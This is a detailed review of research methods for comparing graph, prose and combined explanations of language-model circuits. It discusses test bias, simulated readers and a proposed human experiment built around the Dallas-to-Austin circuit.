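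Verbrugge and colleagues at the University of Leuven then ran their own version of the space travel experiment with 91 secondary school pupils. They used a Dutch translation of the text, shortened to 1,171 words, and added a group that saw the text with six illustrations. After handing in the materials, pupils named the parts of the body that space travel affects and the risks involved, then listed as many causal steps as they could remember for each of five risks.

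| Material | Study time | Causal steps recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram only | 4 minutes | 52% |
| Text and diagram | 8 minutes | 39% |
| Text only | 8 minutes | 34% |
| Text and images | 8 minutes | 33% |

Recall of the main ideas did not differ significantly between the groups, as in the earlier study. But for causal steps, the diagram alone beat every other format in half the time, while adding a diagram to the text made no significant difference. The evidence that the diagram alone beat the text with the diagram is weaker than the printed p-value of 0.0015 implies. That figure is probably a misprint, because the reported test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03. The result needs replication, since each group had only about 23 pupils.

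Verbrugge and colleagues suggest that a diagram takes more effort to understand, and that this effort improves memory. They also concede that the reason may be simpler. The diagram contained only the tested material, whereas pupils with the text had to find the same steps among many other facts that earned no points. This would also explain why pupils with both the text and the diagram did worse than those with the diagram alone, despite having twice as long to study.

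Extra content can therefore lower readers' scores as well as raise them. If a narrative about the Dallas circuit begins with two paragraphs on how researchers label features, and the test has no questions about labelling, narrative readers have spent part of their time on material that cannot raise their scores. The graph would then look better because of two paragraphs that an editor could easily cut.

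### Saying everything twice

Even if each format makes the same claims, readers of the combined format see every claim twice. Psychologists separated the effect of this repetition from the effect of pictures in two experiments with 320 college students, who read about how lightning storms develop. The target facts appeared once in words, twice in words, only in a diagram, or in both words and a diagram.

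Repetition improved both free recall and answers to specific questions. It didn't matter whether the second mention was in words or in a diagram. Pictures as such never improved free recall. They improved answers to specific questions when students studied the material twice, but not significantly when students studied it once.

The groups also studied for different lengths of time. After adjusting for this, repetition no longer had a significant effect on free recall in the first experiment (*p* = 0.07), although it still did in the second. The same adjustment made the benefit of pictures for specific questions significant in both experiments, so pictures probably do help. But if readers of the combined format do better on free recall, a narrative that made each point twice might have worked just as well.

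Verbrugge and colleagues did not include a control group that read the narrative twice, because they expected people to put less effort into an identical text the second time. Results conflict on whether a second format helps more than a second reading. In a 2011 experiment that Verbrugge and colleagues describe, McCrudden's group found that studying a diagram before a text helped more than reading the text twice. But in the experiment by MacLeod and colleagues, students who read the text twice did better than those who had one text and one video.

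Time limits also complicate comparisons between formats. In the Leuven experiment, pupils with the text and the diagram had the same eight minutes as pupils with the text alone, so they had to split it between the two. Without a limit, pupils with both would probably study for longer, and some of their advantage would come from the extra minutes. Researchers can reasonably ask which format teaches most in a fixed time or which teaches most when people study for as long as they want, and recording study times can tell them something about both.

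Repetition isn't always a bias, because an engineer who learns more from the combined format has still learned more and may not care why. Repetition becomes a problem when researchers conclude that graphs and prose complement each other, since repeating the prose could have produced the same gain.

### Differential item functioning

Test designers have a standard method for finding questions that favour one group. They look for differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. For example, a maths question about baseball may be harder for pupils who have never seen a game than for pupils who have, even when both are equally good at maths.

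A common version of the method uses logistic regression:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × ability + *c* × format + *d* × ability × format

Here *p* is the probability of a correct answer, and "format" is 1 for graph readers and 0 for narrative readers. The value of *a* reflects how easy the question is, and *b* reflects how strongly the answer depends on ability. If *c* and *d* are both zero, equally able readers of the two formats are equally likely to answer correctly. A positive *c* gives graph readers an advantage, and *d* allows that advantage to grow or shrink with ability. Comparing all three formats requires another pair of terms for readers of the combined format.

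Suppose the question about routes has *a* = 0, *b* = 1, *c* = 0.8 and *d* = 0, on a scale where average ability is 0. A narrative reader of average ability has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A graph reader of the same ability has log-odds of 0.8, or a 69% chance. If *d* were 0.5, the gap would be about 18 percentage points for readers one unit above average and only 6 for readers one unit below.

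The method works fairly well when people belong to their groups before they learn the material. In a comparison of formats, researchers create the groups by giving people different explanations, and they want to know how much each explanation taught. Suppose graph readers do unusually well on "Can 'Dallas' promote 'Austin' without going through 'Texas'?" The wording might remind them of an arrow they have seen, which would be bias. Or the graph, with its separate line for the shortcut, might have taught them about the shortcut better than the narrative did, which would be a real benefit. Both produce a positive *c*.

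Another problem is that researchers usually estimate ability from the rest of the same test. On a four-question test, for example, graph readers' log-odds of a correct answer might be 0.2 higher than narrative readers' on three questions and 1.2 higher on the fourth. Two explanations fit these answers equally well. Graph readers may understand the circuit slightly better, by 0.2, and the fourth question may favour them by a further 1.0. Or they may understand it much better, by 1.2, and the other three questions may each favour narrative readers by 1.0.

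Analysts usually deal with this by assuming that most of the questions are fair. That assumption would be wrong for a test made mostly of questions about boxes and arrows. If every question favoured graph readers by the same amount, the method would flag none of them, because those readers' higher total scores would look like higher ability.

Measuring ability before people see the explanation, for example with questions about a different circuit, avoids this circularity. But *c* then represents the format's whole effect on that question, including both benefit and bias.

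To tell whether graph readers understand the mechanism better or only benefit from questions that resemble a graph, researchers need a separate measure that they have good reason to consider fair before they see any scores. They could ask readers to predict the outputs of a model that makes systematic mistakes, such as one that names a state's largest city instead of its capital. Each answer is a single word that appears in neither the graph nor the narrative. If graph readers also do better on these predictions, at least some of their advantage is real.

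If the formats tie on the predictions and differ only on the question about the shortcut, bias is still not the only explanation. Graph readers may know more about the shortcut, which the predictions never required. The anchor therefore has to test the same piece of knowledge in a different form. For the shortcut, researchers could use three versions:

- **On a diagram:** Which arrow from "Dallas" avoids the "Texas" box?
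- **In words:** By what routes does "Dallas" make "Austin" more likely?
- **By its consequences:** Researchers switch off the "Texas" features but leave the "Dallas" features on. Is "Austin" now just as likely as the capital of a state that has nothing to do with the prompt, or still more likely?

If graph readers do better only on the diagram version, the form of the question is the likely cause. If they do better on all three versions, the graph probably taught them more about the shortcut. The version about consequences is the most neutral test because it resembles neither format, but researchers have to run the model to get the correct answer. Each reader should get only one version, since any version could give away the answer to the others.

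A common rule of thumb for detecting differential item functioning is to have at least 200 people per group, and many of the experiments described above had fewer than that in total. Researchers can still use a small study to look for questions with very large gaps between formats, but they are unlikely to find modest gaps.

### How exposed each measure is

The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence. Readers can copy answers only while they can see the explanation. Repetition matters most when they have to rely on memory, and study time matters in either case.

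| Measure | Copying answers | Form of response | Unequal content | Repetition and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention test | High | High | High | High |
| Transfer test | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Forward simulation | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Counterfactual simulation | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Intervention prediction | High for neighbouring parts, low for outputs | Medium | High | Low |
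| Self-rated understanding | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Proxy task | Medium | Low | High | High |

Retention tests are the most likely to favour the format they resemble because readers must recall the content of the explanation, which each format presents differently. Mayer accepts any wording, so graph readers don't have to match the narrative's sentences, but this doesn't remove the effect of repetition.

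The low rating for transfer tests under repetition is tentative. Neither repetition nor diagrams made a major difference to transfer in the lightning experiments, but scores were fairly low overall, and the instructions may have led students to prepare for factual questions. Transfer answers are also usually written, which may favour people who have just read a prose description of the mechanism.

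Self-ratings use the same scale for everyone, so the form of response doesn't favour any format. But any extra fact can raise the ratings by making an explanation feel more complete, as may have happened when Truss and colleagues added text to visualisations. The main risks with proxy tasks are that one format contains a clue to the particular fault and that a deadline penalises the format that takes longest to read.

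Forward and counterfactual simulation are the least likely to favour one format, because people answer with a word or a small edit and cannot find the answer in any of the formats. But they are also the easiest measures to pass without knowing the mechanism. Intervention questions that ask for the model's output are a good compromise. For example, "Researchers replace 'Texas' with 'Georgia'. What will the model answer?" uses labels that appear in every format and needs only a one-word answer. Asking which boxes will weaken tests the same circuit but gives graph readers a much larger advantage.

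## Whether language models can take the test in place of people

A fair comparison of formats needs nearly 300 readers per format to detect an effect as small as the average benefit of illustrations. A language model can answer the same questions in minutes, and some researchers already use models in place of readers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one "agent model" with each type of explanation and another with none, then compares how well they predict a model's outputs. It treats the difference as an approximation of how useful the explanation is to people.

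If a model can answer a question only after reading an explanation, the explanation probably contains the information needed. People may still overlook, misread or forget that information, and researchers compare explanation formats largely to find out how often this happens.

### Explainers and simulators

Researchers started using models as readers because networks have too many parts for people to check. Describing every feature of a large open model could take "hundreds of millions, if not billions" of explanations, according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

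Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the usual method at OpenAI. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe how it works:

1. An "explainer" model, GPT-4, sees passages that strongly activate a neuron, along with the neuron's activity on each word. It writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
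2. A "simulator" model, also GPT-4, sees the description and some text, but not the neuron's activity. It predicts the activity on each word.
3. The researchers score the description by the correlation between predicted and actual activity:

*r* = covariance of predicted and actual activity ÷ (standard deviation of predicted × standard deviation of actual)

A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. OpenAI applied the method to all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

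A description that is too broad can still get a fairly high score. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a text of 1,000 words contains "stop" ten times, five of them after one of those words. A simulator told only that the feature responds to "stop" will be wrong half the times it predicts activity, yet it will score about 0.71. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) looked at the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 rated as best explained. These neurons were active only 64% of the time when their descriptions implied they would be.

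Bills and colleagues also proposed a stricter score based on intervention. They replace the neuron's activity with the simulator's predictions and measure how much the model's output changes, compared with replacing it with the neuron's average activity:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activity ÷ change with average activity)

This takes much more computation, so they mostly used the correlation. They also checked that people preferred the high-scoring descriptions, in case GPT-4 was responding to cues that people couldn't interpret. That is reassuring, but people can prefer an explanation without understanding it better.

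In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues adapted the method to groups of neurons in attribution graphs. Each group gets one description of the prompt words that activate it and another of the next words it promotes or suppresses. A simulator uses each description to predict the corresponding scores. The system generates several candidates for each description and keeps the one whose predicted scores correlate best with the actual scores. Another model then summarises the two selected descriptions for human readers.

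To test this, the researchers used eight groups that people had already identified in the Dallas circuit. An expert described the groups from the same data the explainer saw, and the simulator scored both sets of descriptions. For the words that activate a group, the expert's descriptions averaged 0.779 and the explainer's 0.774. For the words a group promotes or suppresses, the expert's averaged 0.648 and the explainer's 0.812.

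The second result is weaker evidence for the explainer than it looks, because the comparison used the best of the explainer's 20 attempts, chosen by the same score. The comparison also shows only which descriptions work better for a language model, and the expert's might still be clearer to people. More importantly for circuits, the simulator reads about one group at a time. It never has to work out how "Dallas" leads to "Austin", so even a perfect score would show only that the boxes have good labels.

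### Comparing simulated readers with people

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, tested how well simulated readers predict human results. Their method, SimEvals, trains an "agent", which is a machine-learning model but not a language model, on the information a participant would see and the correct answers. It then tests the agent on new cases.

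Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks. They took the human results for the first task from Hase and Bansal's study and recruited 80 people for each of the other two, 20 per condition. GAM is a method that shows the separate contribution of each feature.

| Task | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a model's output | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
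| | Anchor | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Predict whether increasing a feature raises the output | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Detect an error in a model's training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

In the second and third tasks, the explanations that gave the agent a large advantage also gave people a significant one. The first task is weaker evidence because the human margins of error overlap. The agent's accuracy predicts people's accuracy poorly. In one case, the agent got every answer right while people got about two-thirds right. Chen and colleagues recommend using the method to choose which explanations to test on people, and warn that small differences between agents may not carry over to people.

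They also leave out how researchers present the information. A graph and a narrative that contain the same claims give an agent the same information, so this method provides no basis for predicting that people will do better with one. Yet presentation mattered in their own pilot studies. People struggled when items had three or more features, so the main study of the second task used two. When the instructions explained the importance scores in more detail, several participants treated the wording as a strategy and didn't learn from feedback.

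*Do Models Explain Themselves?* used a language model as the reader. Participants and GPT-4 each saw a model's answer and its explanation, and judged what answer the explanation implied for an edited question. Besides the precision measure described earlier, the study proposes a measure of generality, which rewards explanations that apply to a wide range of questions:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of edited questions that the explanation answers

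Measuring how similar two questions are needs care when the explanation describes a circuit. One way is to divide the number of content words the questions share by the number that appear in either. Questions about the capital of the state containing Houston and the capital of the state containing Oakland share "capital", "state" and "containing" but differ in the city, so their similarity is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. A pair of questions about two Texas cities also has a similarity of 0.6. By this measure, an explanation that covers every state would seem no more general than one that covers only Texas.

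The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. In one task, the model being explained answered yes-or-no questions. In the other, it chose the better of two replies to a post.

| Task | Between people | People and GPT-4 | People and GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.504 | 0.486 | 0.339 |
| Choosing a reply | 0.265 | 0.296 | 0.058 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, so the study used it in place of people for the second task. But people agreed so little on that task that matching them was an easy standard to meet. The participants had also passed a qualification exam, and the explanations were always in prose and visible while they answered. The result is a good reason to let a model help judge what an explanation implies, but it is weaker evidence of how well ordinary readers would understand a graph.

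The study suggests that GPT-4's judgements may be less noisy than people's. This helps when researchers want to know what an explanation implies, but when they compare formats, they also want to measure people's misreadings. Models' answers may also vary too little. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), human raters disagreed with one another much more than language models did, and people and models agreed only on where the baseline condition ranked. Those were ratings rather than comprehension scores, but a study that used models to estimate the spread of human scores could recruit too few people.

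### Answering without using the explanation

A language model taking the test, like a person, can answer from what it already knows. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, for example whether one would label a biography as a dentist's or a surgeon's. The classifier was wrong on half the test items, so always choosing the true label would score 50%. Given only the task description and the class names, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets.

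To reach 70%, a simulator has to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The simulator had seen no examples of the classifier's behaviour, so the same texts were probably hard for both. This is a particular problem when models stand in for people. If a language model wrongly names Houston as the capital of Texas, another language model may predict the error because it would make the same one, while a person would need the explanation to predict it.

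Adding explanations changed few of the simulators' predictions. Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" didn't solve the problem, because the best-scoring "explanation" then only revealed which name belonged to which label. Poché and colleagues tested models with up to 15 billion parameters and without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models may use explanations better. One of their four main simulators also reversed the pattern the others showed, so relying on a single model is risky.

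*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, by Hong and Roth, reports larger gains. They had GPT-5-mini predict how three small language models would answer 1,204 follow-up questions about short passages, first without an explanation of the model's original answer and then with one. Some explanations were the model's own reasoning or justification, and others were "attributions", which list the parts of the passage that most influenced the answer.

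| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Influential sentence and words, in a fixed template | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
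| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Much of the largest gain came from information about the passage rather than about the model. Reasoning written by Llama raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. A reader who learns mainly what the passage says can do well on this test without learning much about how Llama works.

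The results also depended on which model simulated the reader. Hong and Roth trained small "student" models to imitate the answers, with and without explanations. The students' results were consistent with GPT-5-mini's for reasoning written before the answer, but weakly or negatively related to them for the template explanations. Hong and Roth leave open how closely either kind of reader resembles people.

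Models may also have read about the circuit before the test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated researcher, built on Claude Opus 4.1, that worked out what the parts of six published circuits do. One of these circuits works out who receives something. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then breaks off just as John hands someone a drink, the model completes it with "Mary". When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit without giving it any data, it listed specific components and their roles from memory. GPT-5, which graded the explanations, also showed signs of knowing the circuit. Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task. It could also guess plausible roles for parts of other circuits.

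To see whether Claude was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed shuffled results into its experimental data. Its accuracy hardly fell until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped sharply, so memory can't account for all of its performance. At lower levels of noise, memory may have helped, but Claude may also have recovered the real pattern from the noisy data.

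The Dallas circuit has been public since March 2025, so current models' training data probably includes it. Researchers could test whether a model is answering from memory by giving it a false explanation, in which "Dallas" promotes "Austin" almost entirely through the direct link, and asking what happens when "California" replaces "Texas" inside the network. The model should predict "Austin" if it uses the explanation, but will predict "Sacramento" if it relies on the published result.

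### Why formats are a harder case

Language models usually receive a graph as text, in lines such as "Dallas → Texas, 6". This turns the graph into a list of short statements and removes the layout that people see. In one of Corter and colleagues' experiments, people's scores depended on whether the same causal statements appeared in a line or a column. For a language model, those two versions differ by a few line breaks. These may also affect the model's answers, but there is no reason to expect the same effect as in people.

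Researchers can instead show the model an image of the graph, which keeps the layout. But the model may misread a thin arrow that people see easily, or follow fifty tangled arrows that most people could not. If it does better with the narrative, it may have misread the image, rather than struggled with anything in the graph that would confuse a person.

Another reason for caution is that a simulated reader could undervalue a well-written narrative. In Hong and Roth's results, fluent rewriting produced much smaller gains than a stiff template that quoted the most influential sentence. The rewriting model may have dropped useful details because it had to produce a single concise sentence. But GPT-5-mini also has no trouble with stiff prose, whereas people might lose interest in it or misread it.

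Models and people differ even more in memory. A model can consult every word of an explanation while the text is in its input, and loses access to all of it when researchers remove the text. People remember part of what they read, and how much they remember can depend on the format, as with the rules and weights in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' experiment. A language model that always has the text in its input can't reproduce that effect of format. If researchers told it to pretend to forget, its answers would reflect its predictions about human memory.

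### Screening questions, and what would justify more

Simulated readers are most useful for finding broken questions before researchers pay people to answer them. If a model answers correctly without the explanation, the question may test only general knowledge. If it answers incorrectly with every format of the explanation, the answer key may be wrong or the explanation may lack a necessary fact. If it succeeds only with the narrative, the graph may leave something out. The model doesn't have to think like a person for these checks, as long as a person confirms the fault before removing a question. Automatically removing every question that a model gets wrong with the graph would favour the graph, because those might be the questions that people using the graph find hardest.

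Models can also help with grading. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had two models grade descriptions of circuit parts against a key, and kept the lower grade. These grades agreed with human grades at a kappa of 0.76, compared with 0.83 between the two human graders. The comparison covered only 10 circuits, and language models, including the two graders, had written the descriptions. Brief or ambiguous answers from people may be harder to grade, but the result is promising enough to try model grading on transfer questions, where human scoring is slow.

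Before using models to choose between formats, researchers would need direct evidence that models can predict which format people understand better. None of the studies above tested this for graphs and narratives. Researchers could give people and models the same questions about ten unpublished circuits, each shown as a graph and as a narrative, and record the models' results before collecting any human scores. Suppose people clearly understood five circuits better as graphs and five better as narratives. A model guessing at random would have about a 1% chance of picking the better format for at least nine of the ten.

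Models would need to predict which format helps readers, not just which questions readers find difficult. A question about the relative size of two arrows might be hard in every format, and a model could predict that without predicting which format helps. Researchers would also need separate results for beginners and experts, and for readers with and without the explanation in view. They would have to repeat at least part of the comparison for each new model, since a stronger model may resemble human readers less. If the predictions held up, models could narrow twenty possible layouts down to two or three for people to test.

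## A fair test of graph, narrative and combined formats

Even if language models can narrow the options, choosing between formats will take an experiment with human readers. The nearest one so far is the user study in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*. ELIA is a web application with three pages of analyses of OLMo-2, an open language model, one of which shows a circuit as a graph. A second model writes a prose explanation of each visualisation from an image of it and a summary of its data, and the explanation appears on the same page. Eighteen computer science undergraduates spent about an hour on the study and answered three multiple-choice questions on each page. Average scores were 0.95 for novices, 0.98 for intermediates and 1.00 for experts.

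These scores can't rank the formats, because every student saw the graph and the prose together. The scores could have been the same if the students had learned everything from the prose and nothing from the graph. The study also had no group that answered the questions without an explanation, so some answers may have been obvious without one. And students frequently relied on the facilitator for context, so some of their understanding may have come from that help.

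Separate groups would not have helped much with these questions, because novices averaged 0.95 on the nine questions, or about one mistake for every two people. That leaves almost no room for one format to do better than another. Only three of the nine questions were about the circuit page. The study found no significant correlation between experience and score (0.30, *p* = 0.23), but with 18 people the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7.

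The interviews are more useful for designing a test. Students often felt overwhelmed by the main circuit graph but described a smaller view showing only the paths connected to one chosen feature as "very clear". How much a graph shows may therefore matter as much as the choice between a graph and prose.

### Comparisons outside circuits

No published experiment seems to have shown the same circuit to some people as a graph and to others as prose, and then tested what they understood. Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, compared two ways of putting a circuit into words, but scored the sentences automatically, with points for naming the right components, quoting percentages and mentioning the people in the prompt. Sentences from a language model scored 99% and sentences from a fixed template scored 60%. Mahale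 lists the lack of human evaluation as a limitation. It is a serious one here because a phrase like "L9H9 attends to Mary with 66.5% attention" earns points for detail that most readers couldn't use.

Researchers have compared formats for other kinds of explanation. Two of these studies used the reasoning that a model writes before its answer:

- Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *ReTrace*, found that 18 people understood this reasoning better from two interactive visualisations than from the raw text. But the visualisations also contained labels and summaries that the raw text lacked. The researchers had dropped a third design, a diagram of boxes and arrows much like a circuit graph, after trying it on four experts.
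- *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports that people found the faulty step most accurately with an interactive graph. Its follow-up tests compared each of three interactive formats with plain text, so interactivity may account for some of the graph's advantage.

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, controlled the content more tightly. They asked 213 people to adjust the settings of a simulated egg cooker, with advice from an optimisation program. Everyone first cooked three eggs with no explanation of the advice, then three more with the advice explained by a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text, all containing much the same information. The share of perfect eggs rose from 29% to 54%, with no significant difference between formats.

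Some of that rise may be due to practice, because the eggs without explanations always came first. The task is also a weak test of understanding, since the explanations told people which settings to change, and the rules and the text gave a range for each. The researchers measured understanding only by self-rating.

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024), a study of cancer-risk predictions, shows why content needs this kind of control. People felt they understood a simple type of explanation better than the more complex SHAP type. But when the researchers took format into account, the simple explanation did better than the SHAP charts only when it appeared as text, so the apparent effect of content was probably a preference for text.

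### A protocol for testing readers

A recent survey of mechanistic interpretability at least sets out how to test human readers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, make human interpretability one of five dimensions on which researchers should evaluate their methods, and propose four tasks:

- **Prediction.** People see an explanation and predict the model's behaviour on new inputs.
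- **Identification.** People see outputs that contain errors and look for the cause, with and without the explanation. Researchers record accuracy and time.
- **Intervention.** People propose fixes for the model's errors, and researchers measure how often the fixes work.
- **Agreement.** Several people write explanations of the same material, and researchers measure how well these agree with one another and with machine-written ones.

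The score for the prediction task is the gain in accuracy over a no-explanation baseline. The baseline is the protocol's best feature, and ELIA's study would have been much more informative with one. In the intervention task, people don't have to say what their change will do, as they do in intervention prediction, so some could find a working fix by luck. Agreement between readers is the weakest evidence of understanding, since two people can misread a graph in the same way.

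Barez and colleagues warn that human studies are expensive and that expertise can confound them, because an explanation that is clear to interpretability researchers may be unclear to experts in other fields. Their protocol tests an explanation against no explanation. Comparing two forms of the same explanation requires several more controls.

### One list of claims, five groups of readers

The design below is a proposal that nobody has run. The numbers in its examples are invented, except those taken from named studies.

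Researchers would start with a list of claims about each circuit and produce every format from that list. For the Dallas circuit, the list would contain the seven claims in the earlier narrative and two more. The first is that the shortcut from "Dallas" leads to "say Austin", which the graph shows but is missing from the narrative. The second is that the model handles other US cities the same way, which would appear as a caption under the graph and a sentence in the narrative.

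ELIA has a tool that could help with checking by extracting the separate claims from its machine-written prose and comparing them with the data. Of 46 claims about the main circuit graph, 45 passed. This check can find false claims, but not true claims that are missing from the graph. To find those, researchers could show each format to a few people who have not seen the list and ask them to write down every claim they can find. If they find a claim in the narrative but not in the graph, one of the two needs editing.

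The test needs several circuits, because a single circuit's graph might be unusually tidy. Six would be reasonable, and they should have different structures so that studying one doesn't help people understand the next. A good second circuit comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Other circuits could come from Patel and colleagues, who automatically grouped and labelled the graphs of 1,000 Wikipedia prompts and had a language model flag the interesting ones.

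The researchers would assign readers at random to five groups:

- **Graph**
- **Narrative**
- **Combined**, with the graph and narrative side by side
- **Narrative twice**, with a second version that makes the same claims in different words
- **No explanation**, with only the prompt and the model's output

Kayser and colleagues used a similar set of conditions for chest X-rays, but every doctor worked in all of them. Separate groups are safer here because someone who has just studied a graph may picture the next narrative as a graph. The fourth group is needed because readers of the combined format see every claim twice, and they might do just as well with two narratives.

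Everyone would first read the same introduction, which explains what a feature is, what it means to suppress one, and how to read an arrow. They would then have four minutes with the explanation of each circuit, whatever its format, and the software would record when they indicated they were ready to move on. People given no explanation would spend the four minutes on puzzles. The explanation would then disappear, and after a minute on an unrelated task, readers would answer eight questions about that circuit. Six circuits would take a little under an hour.

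A second version of the experiment could let people read as long as they like. Researchers could also add a seventh circuit with the explanation left in view, to see whether low scores come from forgetting.

### Eight questions about Dallas

Each question has four options and exists in two versions. In one, readers choose from written answers. In the other, they answer on a diagram that shows the labeled boxes rearranged and without arrows. If the question is about a link, the options on the diagram are four dotted lines. Each reader would answer a random half of the questions in words and the other half on diagrams.

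| Measure | Question | Answer in words | Answer on the diagram | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | What does the model output after "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is"? | "Sacramento" | Put "Sacramento" in the output box | Published for Haiku |
| Forward simulation | What does it output after "Fact: the capital of Dallas is"? | Probably "Austin" | Put "Austin" in the output box | Still to run |
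| Intervention prediction | Researchers replace "Texas" with "Georgia" inside the model. What does it output for Dallas? | "Atlanta" | Put "Atlanta" in the output box | Published for Haiku |
| Intervention prediction | Researchers suppress the "capital" features. What happens to the "Texas" features? | Little or nothing | Mark the "Texas" box "unchanged" | Published for Haiku |
| Transfer | The model answers "Houston". Which link most likely failed? | From "capital" to "say a capital" | Choose the line between those boxes | Still to run |
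| Transfer | Which group would you suppress to make the model name some other state's capital? | "Dallas" | Choose the "Dallas" box | Published for Haiku; other options still to run |
| Retention | Which word besides "Dallas" activates the "Texas" features? | "State" | Choose the "state" box | The explanation |
| Retention | Which of these four links is weak? | From "Dallas" to "say Austin" | Choose the line between those boxes | The explanation |

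The retention questions come last, and readers can't go back, because the wording of a later question could give away an earlier answer.

Researchers would leave four of the eight questions out of the main score and report their results separately. Anyone who knows US geography can answer the Oakland question, so it serves as an attention check. Readers can answer the question about suppressing "capital" just by tracing arrows, and the two retention questions test memory for the explanation. The other four questions require readers to work something out, and there would be 24 of these across the six circuits.

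The rhyming circuit can supply harder questions. For example, researchers could ask readers whether the last word of the second line would change if "rabbit" and "habit" were suppressed and "green" activated only at the word just before the end of that line. Anthropic's researchers made this change at one position after another, and it affected the last word only at the line break. Many people would guess that the change has an effect just before the end of the line because it is so close to the last word.

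### Running the model for the answers

Outside researchers can't change Haiku's internal parts, so they would need to rebuild the explanation and questions around an open model. Gemma-2-2B is a good candidate because it has a public graph for the Dallas prompt, and Birardi and Paulo have released their code and data from 44,596 interventions on it.

Their results show that an intervention question should say which groups of features were changed. They tried to change the model's answer from one state's capital to another's. At the default strength, this succeeded 24.1% of the time when they changed only the features for the state, 43.6% when they also changed those for the capital, and 31.5% when they changed those for the city as well. "Researchers replace 'Texas' with 'Georgia'" could describe any of these interventions. Readers also need the introduction to explain what a replacement involves.

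The strength of the amplification causes similar problems. Birardi and Paulo amplified the new features by a factor of 20 by default, but when they searched for better settings, most of the successful factors were near 2.4 or 6.9. In one failed swap at the default strength, the model's first output was a fragment of computer code.

Mahale's circuit is another reason not to take the test's correct answers from the explanation. The circuit consists of six attention heads, parts of the model that move information between words. According to the prose explanation, the model answers "Mary" because these heads attend to her name, so a reader would expect the model to do much worse without them. Removing all six reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 22% on average, apparently because other parts took over.

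Researchers should finish the explanations before they run the interventions. Anthropic's team similarly chose feature labels and groups before measuring the effects of suppressing them. Otherwise, researchers may be tempted to adjust a narrative to fit the answer key, and they might not do the same for the graph.

### Scoring the answers

With four options, people who know nothing will get about 25% right. The usual correction puts them at zero:

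corrected score = (share correct − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25)

A reader who answers 18 of 24 questions correctly has a raw score of 75% and a corrected score of 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or 67%. Since every question has the same number of options, the correction can't change how the formats rank. But it widens the gaps between them, turning 10 raw points into about 13, so researchers need to say which scale they are using. The comparison with the no-explanation group still matters more than the comparison with chance.

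To separate what people learned from how they answered, researchers could fit a mixed logistic model to the raw answers:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × format + *c* × mode + *d* × format × mode + reader + question

As in the test for differential item functioning, *p* is the probability of a correct answer, and "format" is 1 for graph readers and 0 for narrative readers. "Mode" is 1 for answers on the diagram and 0 for answers in words. The last two terms, which make the model "mixed", allow for some readers being better than others and some questions being harder. With all five groups, the model needs four format terms instead of one, each with its own interaction. It should also include a term for the circuit, since questions about the same circuit have a lot in common.

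The interaction, *d*, shows whether graph readers gain more than narrative readers from answering on a diagram. Suppose that *a* = 0, *b* = 0.4, *c* = −0.2 and *d* = 0.6. An average reader would then have these chances of answering an average question correctly:

| | Answer in words | Answer on the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 50% | 45% |
| Graph | 60% | 69% |
| Graph's lead | 10 points | 24 points |

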